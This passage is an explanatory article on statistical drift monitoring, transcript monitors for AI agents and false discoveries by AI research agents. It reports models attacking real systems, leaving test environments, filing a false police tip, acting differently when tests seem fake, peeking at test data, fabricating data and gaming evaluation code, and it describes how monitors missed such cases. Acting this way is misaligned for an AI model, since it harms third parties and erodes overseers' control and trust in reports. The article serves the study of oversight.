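A change in the patients' ages is a covariate shift, and a change in the risk at a given age is a concept shift. A detector that looks only at ages could raise a false alarm about the young adults and would miss the new microbe.

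### Betting that something has changed

A monitor can instead track the program's errors. It scores each prediction by the gap between the predicted risk and what happened to the patient, then ranks each new score among the earlier ones to get a conformal p-value. These p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, and bunch near 0 if large errors become more common.

A conformal test martingale uses these p-values in the kind of betting game that produces e-values. The gambler again starts with $1, and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Before each patient, she sets $\epsilon$ to −1, 0 or 1. When the p-value $p$ arrives, her money grows or shrinks by the factor

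$$h(p) = 1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5).$$

With $\epsilon = -1$ she bets on small p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies her money by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. With $\epsilon = 0$ she sits out the round. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1 whatever she chooses. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.)

The monitor raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches a set amount, such as $100. If nothing has changed, Ville's theorem limits the chance of an alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. A higher chance would raise her average wealth above the $1 she started with, which is impossible in a fair game.

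The guarantee limits false alarms but does not determine how fast the monitor detects a real change. Suppose that after a shift the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. A gambler who always sets $\epsilon = -1$ would typically turn $1 into $100 after about 27 patients.

### Adapting to harmless shifts

A standard martingale can also raise an alarm when more young adults arrive, because their smaller errors change the ranking. WATCH avoids this by weighting the earlier patients. If young adults become twice as common, each earlier young adult counts about twice as much in the ranking. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish new patients from earlier ones, and SALAD corrects simulated collisions in much the same way.

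WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, which determines when the reweighting starts. Comparing the two martingales suggests what has changed.

| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A mild shift in the inputs |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too unfamiliar to adapt to |
| Detects no change | Alarm | A new relation between inputs and outcomes |

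This diagnosis can fail when two changes happen at once. If the new microbe appeared just as the hospital began admitting much older patients, WATCH would attribute the whole problem to unfamiliar inputs.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on US medical spending records. They fed a program 3,000 records one at a time and changed the mix of people after the first 500, in a way that did not make the program's predictions less reliable. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In a test on photographs, mild changes in brightness set off the standard martingale but not WATCH, which did raise an alarm when the changes became severe.

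For harmful concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with a method that tracks the program's errors directly, and limited both to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. On the medical records, WATCH needed 116 records on average to detect the shift, and the other method needed 537. On two other data sets, the delays were 190 versus 603 and 173 versus 803. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting added almost no delay.

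The original proof of WATCH's guarantee contained an error. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected it by adding the condition that new data may depend on which earlier cases occurred, but not on their order. The shifts in their experiments meet this condition.

A bigger limitation is that the main martingale needs the correct answer for every case. A hospital usually learns whether a patient developed sepsis, but a company that runs a chatbot seldom learns whether an answer was right.

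### When correct answers are scarce

Prediction-powered risk monitoring needs correct answers for only a few cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second AI model as a judge and correct its mistakes with a small sample that people have checked:

$$\text{error rate} \approx \text{judge's rate on unchecked answers} + (\text{true rate} - \text{judge's rate})_{\text{checked answers}}.$$

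Suppose the judge marks 12% of 1,500 unchecked answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 15 wrong, only 11 of which the judge had marked. The estimated error rate is 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however lenient or strict the judge is, and a more accurate judge makes the estimate more precise. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error since release exceeds the error before release by more than a chosen margin.

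In one test, the researchers monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. At each step the monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 without. The table shows when the true average error passed the limit and when each method raised an alarm.

| | Language model | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error passes the limit | 280 | 600 |
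| Alarm with a judge and correct labels | about 500 | about 760 |
| Alarm with correct labels only | about 530 | about 800 |

The judge saved a modest 30 to 40 steps, and its quality mattered. The alarm for the language model came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with the weakest judge. On the images, a third method that used no correct labels raised no alarm during the test.

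Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in their main comparisons, which may be too high for an alarm that takes a model out of service. In a separate check with a 15% target, the false-alarm rate stayed below it throughout.

Averaging over the whole period since release also makes the monitor slow to detect late changes. Suppose the error jumps from 10% to 30% and the limit is 15%. After 1,000 normal steps, the average takes 333 more steps to pass the limit. After 10,000 normal steps, it takes 3,333.

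### A shift after a long quiet period

Gamblers have a similar problem. A bet can be fair on average and still lose money in a typical run, because a gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% turns $1 into 96 cents. The gambler who always sets $\epsilon = -1$ would typically have about one cent left after 100 ordinary patients. If the shift came then, she would need about 53 patients instead of 27 to reach $100.

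Another weakness of a standard martingale is that it ranks each new score among all the earlier ones. After a shift, the unusual scores enter the ranking and later ones begin to look normal. Conditional conformal martingales avoid this by always comparing new scores with the same reference set. A limited reference set describes ordinary scores only approximately, so the method deducts a little of the gambler's money on every bet to prevent false alarms. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a steady bet makes money only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.04.

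Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve the problem of late shifts by dividing the dollar among many gamblers. One gambler starts betting at each observation and keeps her share in cash until then, so the gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Her share is only about $0.0000025 if the shift comes after 4,000 observations. But if the quiet period had been twice as long, she would need only slightly more than one extra doubling of her money. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the quiet period. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same permanent limit on false alarms can avoid this growth.

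In a test of the method, an image classifier received 8,000 clean photographs and then corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the method detected the change after a median of 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for the earlier conditional martingale. Both kept their false-alarm rates below the 5% target, while the standard martingale's rate reached 10% in one setting.

This monitor doesn't need correct answers because its score is the classifier's uncertainty about each image. It therefore cannot separate a harmless shift from a harmful one, and Liu and colleagues note that its power to detect a shift depends on whether the shift changes the score. The same applies to other scores a company might use with it, such as those from detectors on a model's internal activations.

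### What monitors have caught and missed

Martingales and average error rates reveal lasting changes across many cases, but an AI agent can do harm with a single action. Companies therefore also use monitors that check individual transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The tip had little effect, but Anthropic's monitoring had not led to a warning while detectives might still have acted on it.

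Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms and reached restricted data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did minimal damage. Models that use the web ordinarily fill in forms, so a monitor has to consider what the form is for.

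Anthropic has published more about how well its monitors work in connection with four more serious incidents. In each, a model attacked real computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth, from January, in a group of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

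Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. In these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and an internal research model broke into other people's accounts. The table shows how much of each transcript the monitors flagged.

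| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against cyberattacks | over 40% of turns | over 40% of turns | over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode, which blocks risky actions | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Later review by another model | about 1% of actions | about 50% of actions | enough to raise an alarm |

The filters would have stopped all three attacks, since a single flagged turn ends the session. But they also flagged the instructions for the exercise and many turns before the models reached the internet. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity exercises because they flag too much. This result is therefore weak evidence that the filters can distinguish a real attack from a permitted exercise.

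The later review would probably have missed the most serious incident. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the reviewing model treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed this reasoning and showed the reviewer only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%. The review would have caught the research model mainly because that model eventually identified and described the harm.

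A false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that a monitor flags, and none of these percentages measures that. The first stage of the large scan searched for web addresses and flagged 1.9% of transcripts, but many of those did contain one.

At this scale, even a very low false positive rate would produce many false alarms. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. A monitor that flagged all seven and 0.01% of the other 481 million transcripts would raise about 48,000 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be true, it could flag only about one in every 69 million harmless transcripts.

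### Comparing the controls

The controls that make collider searches trustworthy might do the same for AI monitoring. The table lists the closest equivalents in AI monitoring.

| Collider search | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| A stable background of ordinary collisions | Ordinary transcripts from one version of a model |
| A control region with almost no signal | Transcripts that people believe are harmless |
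| Simulated signals added to the data | Staged misbehaviour or recordings of past incidents |
| A detector fixed before physicists see the data | A monitor fixed before new transcripts arrive |
| New collisions or a second experiment | New transcripts, other records or outside investigators |

The physics of ordinary jets stays the same from year to year, and a collider's detector usually changes slowly, with effects that physicists can measure. An AI company can replace its whole background, the ordinary behavior against which anomalies are judged, in a day by releasing a new model. In one of Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In another, Mythos 5 tried to leave its test environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. Reference transcripts from one version may therefore be a poor guide to the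 next.

The company at least knows the date of each update, so it can collect new reference transcripts. To flag a transcript at a conformal p-value of 1 in 100,000, it needs at least 99,999 reference transcripts from the new version. A popular service could record that many quickly, but someone also has to establish that they are harmless. The monitor is therefore weakest in the period after an update, when people also know the least about the model.

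### Harmless transcripts and staged tests

A closed test environment is a good control region only if the model really has no internet access and so cannot attack anyone outside. The four incidents happened in environments that were supposed to be closed, and the one from January went unnoticed for about seven months. A monitor calibrated on transcripts from those environments would have classified an attack as ordinary behaviour.

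Even a few such mistakes can matter. With 9,999 clean reference transcripts, a new transcript more extreme than all of them gets a p-value of 0.0001. If ten of the reference transcripts contain equally extreme misbehaviour, the p-value rises to 0.0011. Even if people read a random 1,000 of the reference transcripts and found nothing wrong, up to 0.3% of the rest could still be harmful (at 95% confidence). Physicists can choose a control region by working out where a heavy particle would send its jets, but AI companies have no comparable theory of where misbehaviour cannot occur.

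Another problem with injection tests is that an AI model may behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. In an earlier study of simulated office work, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested and more when it stated that the situation was real. In the exercises based on the 2026 incidents, however, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. A staged test could therefore understate or overstate misbehaviour, and no single correction would fix both errors.

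Replaying a recorded incident avoids this difficulty when the aim is to test the monitor, because the actions have already happened and how the model interpreted its surroundings no longer matters. But few recordings exist. Even if the three incidents were a random sample of all possible ones, catching all three would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%. All three are also cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had never included one that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

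### Changing a monitor and confirming its alarms

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor, built after the incidents, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that it reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but the company designed it with those incidents in mind. This is like testing an excess on the same collisions in which it was found, so only later incidents can show how well the monitor works.

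It would be irresponsible to leave a faulty monitor unchanged just to keep the statistics valid. The betting approach is more flexible than a collider search. A gambler can change her bet after every transcript without losing the limit on false alarms, as long as she chooses each new bet before seeing the next transcript. If the company changes the score itself, it needs reference transcripts that nobody used to design the new score.

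Blocking an AI system's action can change what it does next, whereas discarding one collision in a physics experiment does not affect the next. When Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with auto mode switched on, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target. A detection rate measured on old transcripts may therefore change once the monitor starts blocking actions.

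Physicists confirm an excess with data from new collisions. An AI company can rerun a model from the same point, but this measures the model's tendencies and cannot confirm what happened in the original run. The research model stopped its attack in the real incident but continued it in most of the reruns. A second monitor that reads the same transcript cannot independently confirm the first monitor's finding either, because the same misleading passage could deceive both.

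Records kept by someone else are better evidence. The Philadelphia police could confirm the false tip from their own website, without Anthropic's logs. Tests by another organisation also help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. This resembles CMS finding an excess where ATLAS had already seen one. But in both sets of tests, the model was given a hacking task with the usual safeguards switched off, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

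Outside reviewers can also examine a company's evidence. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but not incidents that the company's monitors missed. Anthropic agreed to let METR search transcripts from outside the period in which the four cybersecurity incidents occurred, so METR could find cases that the company had overlooked.

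## False discoveries in research done by AI agents

Monitors look for harmful actions, but an AI agent that follows every instruction can still report a false scientific result. It can run a hundred analyses in an afternoon and write a paper about the best one without mentioning the other 99.

### The best of a hundred attempts

Imagine that an agent invents a hundred methods for sorting examples into two classes and measures each on the same 1,000 test examples. In truth, every method is right 70% of the time. Chance moves a score on 1,000 examples by about 1.4 percentage points, and the best of a hundred scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The winning method therefore seems to be right almost 74% of the time. (This assumes that the methods make mistakes on different examples. If their mistakes overlap, the false improvement is smaller.)

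People also pick their best result after the fact, but unlike agents, they need hours or days for each attempt, which limits how many unreported trials they can run.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose between their own experiments. Researchers normally use validation data to choose a method and keep the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores, so that the worst experiment on the other data had the best test score. A system that ignored the test data would have made the same choices as before.

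| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems were clearly using the test scores, so the accuracy they report will tend to be too high.

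An agent's instructions can also steer its analysis. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They asked one to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no connection. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first reported a small effect with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported no effect, with a p-value of 0.855.

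The agents' conclusions conflict more than their numbers do. For the same difference in vitamin D, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire. The second agent's 95% interval ran from a drop of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect, but someone who read only its conclusion could take it as evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

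### AI agents search collider data

In *Agents of Discovery* (2026), Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues tested a team of four AI agents on simulated collisions from the LHC Olympics. One agent planned the analysis, one wrote code and two reviewed the work. The agents received 121,352 ordinary events mixed with 772 from a new particle, and a separate sample of pure background. The task was easier than a real search because the researchers had already picked out the range of masses that contained the particle and supplied a perfect background sample. But the agents had no labelled practice data, which the human competitors had.

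The researchers ran the team 16 times with each of four OpenAI models in August and September 2025. The gain in the table is the factor by which selecting events with the agent's classifier could raise the signal's significance.

| Model | Valid runs, of 16 | Average gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1.3 | $0.87 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 1.8 | $0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 3.4 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 4.5 | $1.21 |

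GPT-5 looked for a bump in every run, and in half of its runs it kept the mass of the jet pair out of the classifier's training, which helps to prevent sculpting. No other model did so. GPT-5's best runs reached gains of around 15, comparable with methods developed by physicists. But the researchers calculated each gain at the best possible threshold, which they found after the run by using the true labels. An agent working on real data would have to choose a threshold without those labels.

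A good classifier did not always lead to the right conclusion. GPT-4.1 usually reported that there was no new particle. In one run on the full range of masses, it built a classifier with a gain of about 30 but gave up because most of the scores were close to 0.5. Only 0.1% of those events were signal, so even an ideal classifier would have given most events a score near 0.5.

Another GPT-4.1 run reported that nearly all the events were signal. The coding agent had given the classifier a label showing which sample each event came from, so it could separate the samples perfectly. The planning agent recognised that the result was implausible but misidentified the cause, and the same mistake appeared when it repeated the analysis.

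These tests cannot measure how often the agents would raise a false alarm, because every mixed sample contained a signal. An agent that always announced a new particle would have been right every time. In the closest thing to a false-alarm test, the researchers told GPT-4.1 that a new particle was present and asked for its mass. Its answers were scattered across the whole range, and it sometimes claimed high significance for a wrong one.

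GPT-4.1's average performance was fairly stable over five days, but individual runs varied so much that Diefenbacher and colleagues consider it necessary to repeat runs and select among them. In a real search, selecting among runs this way would add hidden trials.

Yue, Liu and Gonski (2026), in *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning*, tested newer models on LHC Olympics data. Each model had 30 minutes to write a search program, which the researchers then ran on hidden data. The score was

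$$R = S^{3/4}\,Q^{1/4},$$

where $S$ measures sensitivity to the signal and $Q$ measures how well the program avoids sculpting a false bump. Both run from 0 to 1, so a program that fails completely on either gets zero.

Eight models scored between 0.203 and 0.911, and three scored lower than a simple weak-supervision program, which scored 0.436. Some agents chose their thresholds on the practice data and overestimated their score on the hidden data by up to 0.55. The most successful agent tested its method on samples with a weak signal and on samples with no signal. It also relied on the supplied background being accurate, which physicists cannot assume in a real search.

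A second task did test for false alarms. Each program searched twelve hidden sets of photon pairs for new particles. Each set contained zero, one or two, and four sets contained none. Six of the eight programs made no false claim on those four. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a program that raised a false alarm half the time would still pass all four about once in 16 tries. One agent had lowered its thresholds to find more pairs of particles. Its program reported two particles in every set that contained two, but it also reported one in a set that contained none.

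### What the finished paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues looked for three other faults in automated research. They invented a task in which a program has to sort strings of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not know the answers from their training.

The first fault was choosing easy data sets. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list, regardless of what they were. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth when it could see the best existing score for each data set, compared with 18% when it could not.

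To test whether the systems peeked at the test data, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a program that didn't peek couldn't be expected to score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked, but in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the change in data.

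The third fault was reporting only the more flattering of two accuracy measures. The researchers found no sign of this, although the order in which they listed the measures affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported.

A reader can't see most of these problems in the finished paper. For each kind of fault, Luo and colleagues asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check 200 cases, half of them faulty.

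| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44% | 30% |

When given only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but the false positive rate was still high. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular fault, the auditor would flag about 78 of them and about 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would have the fault. A journal could use it to decide which papers to examine more closely, but not to reject papers automatically.

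Many developers do not publish the records such an audit needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released execution logs or the random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

### Ideas that nobody rejects

Some systems ask one AI model to propose hypotheses and another to judge them. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

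In 0.8% of their papers, the human authors predicted that an effect would be absent, and every AI model did so much less often. In 91% of the cases where the human authors made such a prediction, none of the models did. This could mean that fewer studies set out to show where a theory stops working. It does not directly show that AI research produces false results, because a scientist who expects an effect can still run a fair test and find nothing.

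The AI judges are a more immediate concern. They gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly good rating, while the scientists gave weak ones low ratings, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings never exceeded 0.35. The judges also favoured AI-generated hypotheses. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average of 6.7 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.4.

Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their preferences better than existing AI judges did. However, a judge that agrees with experts can still be wrong. The scientists were more willing to pursue probable, familiar ideas than novel ones, and a judge trained on their ratings may learn the same preference.

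### High scores without a discovery

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is evaluated. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites programs to run faster on graphics chips. Sakana reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster. A user who timed one of them found it slower than the original. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs pass the correctness check without doing the required work, and Sakana acknowledged the mistake. The user's timing exposed the fault because it did not rely on Sakana's evaluation code.

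A similar problem arose in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which compared how well several AI systems predict the effects of mutations on proteins. The test used ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory measurements of these effects. The researchers had to exclude one system, Kosmos, because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. An early run of their own system, DiscoveryAgent, had also downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. They went back to a copy saved before the download, blocked access to the data and continued from there. If they had not checked for this, results from a program that had seen the answers could have been mistaken for an advance in biology.

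Optimising a score can produce false discoveries even without cheating. In the search for particles in photon pairs, Yue and colleagues had the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B rewrite its own search programs over 20 generations, mostly keeping those that scored best on artificial data.

| | Generation 12 | Generation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on the hidden data | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Score on hidden data with no particle | 0.90 | 0.48 |

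The average score on the artificial data had reached 0.99 by generation 10. On a data set with no particle, a program scores 1 if it makes no claim and 0 otherwise, so by the end the programs were claiming a false discovery about half the time. Someone who saw only the score on the artificial data would have had no reason to stop.

### An error budget built into the software

One remedy is to make the software count every test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it can select any, but an agent usually tests one idea, looks at the result and then thinks of the next. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses an existing method called LORD, which sets a limit for each p-value as it arrives. (DISCO, the method for auditing AI models, has a similar aim but waits until the search ends before it selects discoveries.)

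LORD works like a budget. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds more. The limit for test number $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j < t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate, $W_0$ is the starting budget and $\tau_j$ is the position of the $j$-th discovery. The numbers $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ get smaller, add up to at most 1, and determine how the budget is spread over later tests. Sargsyan's example uses a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.5%.

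| Test | p-value | Limit | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.00093 | no |

The first discovery raises the limit for the next test about ninefold. The second test would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but its p-value is far above its own limit.

The limits can never add up to more than $\alpha$ times the number of discoveries (or $\alpha$ if there are none). If an idea is wrong, the chance that its p-value falls below its limit equals the limit, so the expected number of false discoveries is the expected sum of the limits for the wrong ideas. This is therefore at most 5% of the expected number of discoveries, counting a run with no discoveries as having one.

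Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true. The counts below follow from the rates in that simulation.

| | True discoveries | False discoveries | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.05 | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| LORD | 58 | fewer than 1 | 1.1% |

LORD removed nearly all the false discoveries but also lost more than half of the true ones. It was much stricter than its 5% target required.

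In Sargsyan's software, an agent cannot test a hypothesis without updating the budget. Trusted code, rather than the agent's, runs each test on data reserved for that hypothesis. But with 50 hypotheses, each test gets only a fiftieth of the reserved data, so chance fluctuations are about seven times as large as they would be with all the data.

The budget is useless if the p-values are wrong. In one experiment, Sargsyan tried five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. A common but invalid test gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, and LORD accepted all three. A valid test on separate data gave p-values of 0.125 or more, so none was accepted, although at least one of the changes helps. With a larger data set, the valid procedure found all three real improvements and rejected two useless changes.

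Sargsyan also checked whether agents could reach the reserved data. When the instructions told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to load any test data it could find, every working program it wrote tried to read the file. All succeeded in an ordinary environment, and none succeeded in a sandbox without the file. With normal instructions, the programs never tried. This is good evidence that the sandbox works, but weak evidence about how often agents cheat unprompted. The sandbox was still separate from the main system, which did not use it.

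An agent could still make any new method look good by comparing it with a poor one. A person could also run the whole system ten times and publish only the best run, since the budget covers only the tests within a single run.

### Trying to break a result

Fa and Culjak propose that agents should focus on trying to refute a claim before anyone publishes it. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try other reasonable choices of data and method just as easily. They give the example of POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail and combines the results using e-values. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates and took much less time.

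POPPER can only reanalyse existing data, so it may miss a fault in the data. Fa and Culjak argue that a convincing refutation often needs a new experiment, which can take months and cost far more than the analysis. Attempts at refutation also need a limit on errors. If a true claim faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reject it.

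Queen and colleagues use audit agents, which search a project's complete record for errors. In one experiment, they altered 25 of the 50 claims in a DiscoveryAgent report to make the results look better than they were. An audit agent with access to the records identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are true, and 1 is perfect.) Without the records, the score fell to 0.27.

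They then gave eight people an hour to find errors inserted into a paper. Those with an audit agent found 3.5 of the errors on average, and those with only the paper and the code found 0.25. The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The inserted errors also contradicted the project's records, which makes them easier to catch than a flawed analysis that the records describe accurately.

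The auditors missed an error that hides trials. Another agent's report originally included a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to measure the model's final performance. The researchers deleted the warning, and none of the three auditors who could have noticed this did, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

### Proofs and old photographs

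Hidden trials do not make a mathematical result less reliable if a computer can check the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so an accepted proof is just as certain if the agent tried a million other arguments first. Ding and colleagues therefore rank proof checkers as the strongest form of verification for AI research.

People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it does. Sargsyan used Lean to prove a limit on false discoveries for LORD, and a reader has to compare the formal definitions with the usual ones to know what the proof covers. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Sargsyan found a case in which rounding pushed a limit above the remaining budget by less than one part in a quadrillion. The excess was harmless, but the theorem did not rule it out, so a second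 proof had to cover the rounded arithmetic.

Astronomers can sometimes test a discovery against photographs that other people took years earlier. In *Claude and I Found a Dwarf Planet Candidate* (2026), Wolk describes working with Anthropic's Claude to find signs of a distant object in the Rubin Observatory's 2025 data. For a week, the object did not seem to appear in any older survey, which was suspicious for something so bright. Then a newer version of Claude found a bug in the code that calculated the orbit. After the bug was fixed, Wolk compared about 50 billion possible orbits with old images from two other telescopes, and one orbit matched. The object appeared in 13 images from 2013 to 2019, and that orbit fits every recorded position to within 0.08 arcseconds, about the width of a small coin seen from 50 km away.

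Testing 50 billion orbits creates many chances for a false match. If an unrelated speck had a 1% chance of lying close enough to an orbit's predicted position in any one image, about 500 million orbits would match a single image by chance. But if the specks in different images are independent, the chance that any orbit would match all 13 images is less than one in a quadrillion. A full calculation would also have to count any images that should have shown the object but did not.

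The old images are strong evidence that the object exists, because neither Wolk nor Claude could have influenced them. They do not establish that it is a dwarf planet, which must be massive enough for gravity to make it round. Wolk estimates that it is about 590 km wide, but a small, shiny object can look as bright as a large, dark one. Rubin's data had already yielded another dwarf planet candidate, 2026 ED138, which a member of the observatory's team found (LSST:UK, *First dwarf planet candidate discovered by Rubin*, 2026).

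### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Most scientists have neither a proof checker nor an archive that can settle a question in a week. If AI speeds up the early stages of their research but not the experiments, untested hypotheses will pile up. Fa and Culjak warn that agents can also produce publishable claims faster than other scientists can verify them.

A longer list of ideas does not lead to more discoveries if a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test. If it can test ten hypotheses a month and one in 20 is right, it will make a discovery about every two months, whether its agents propose 20 ideas or 2,000. If it could pick out the better ideas, so that one in five of those it tested was right, it would make two discoveries a month with the same equipment. The AI judges that Bao and colleagues tested would be little help in choosing, because they rated almost every idea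 as fairly good.
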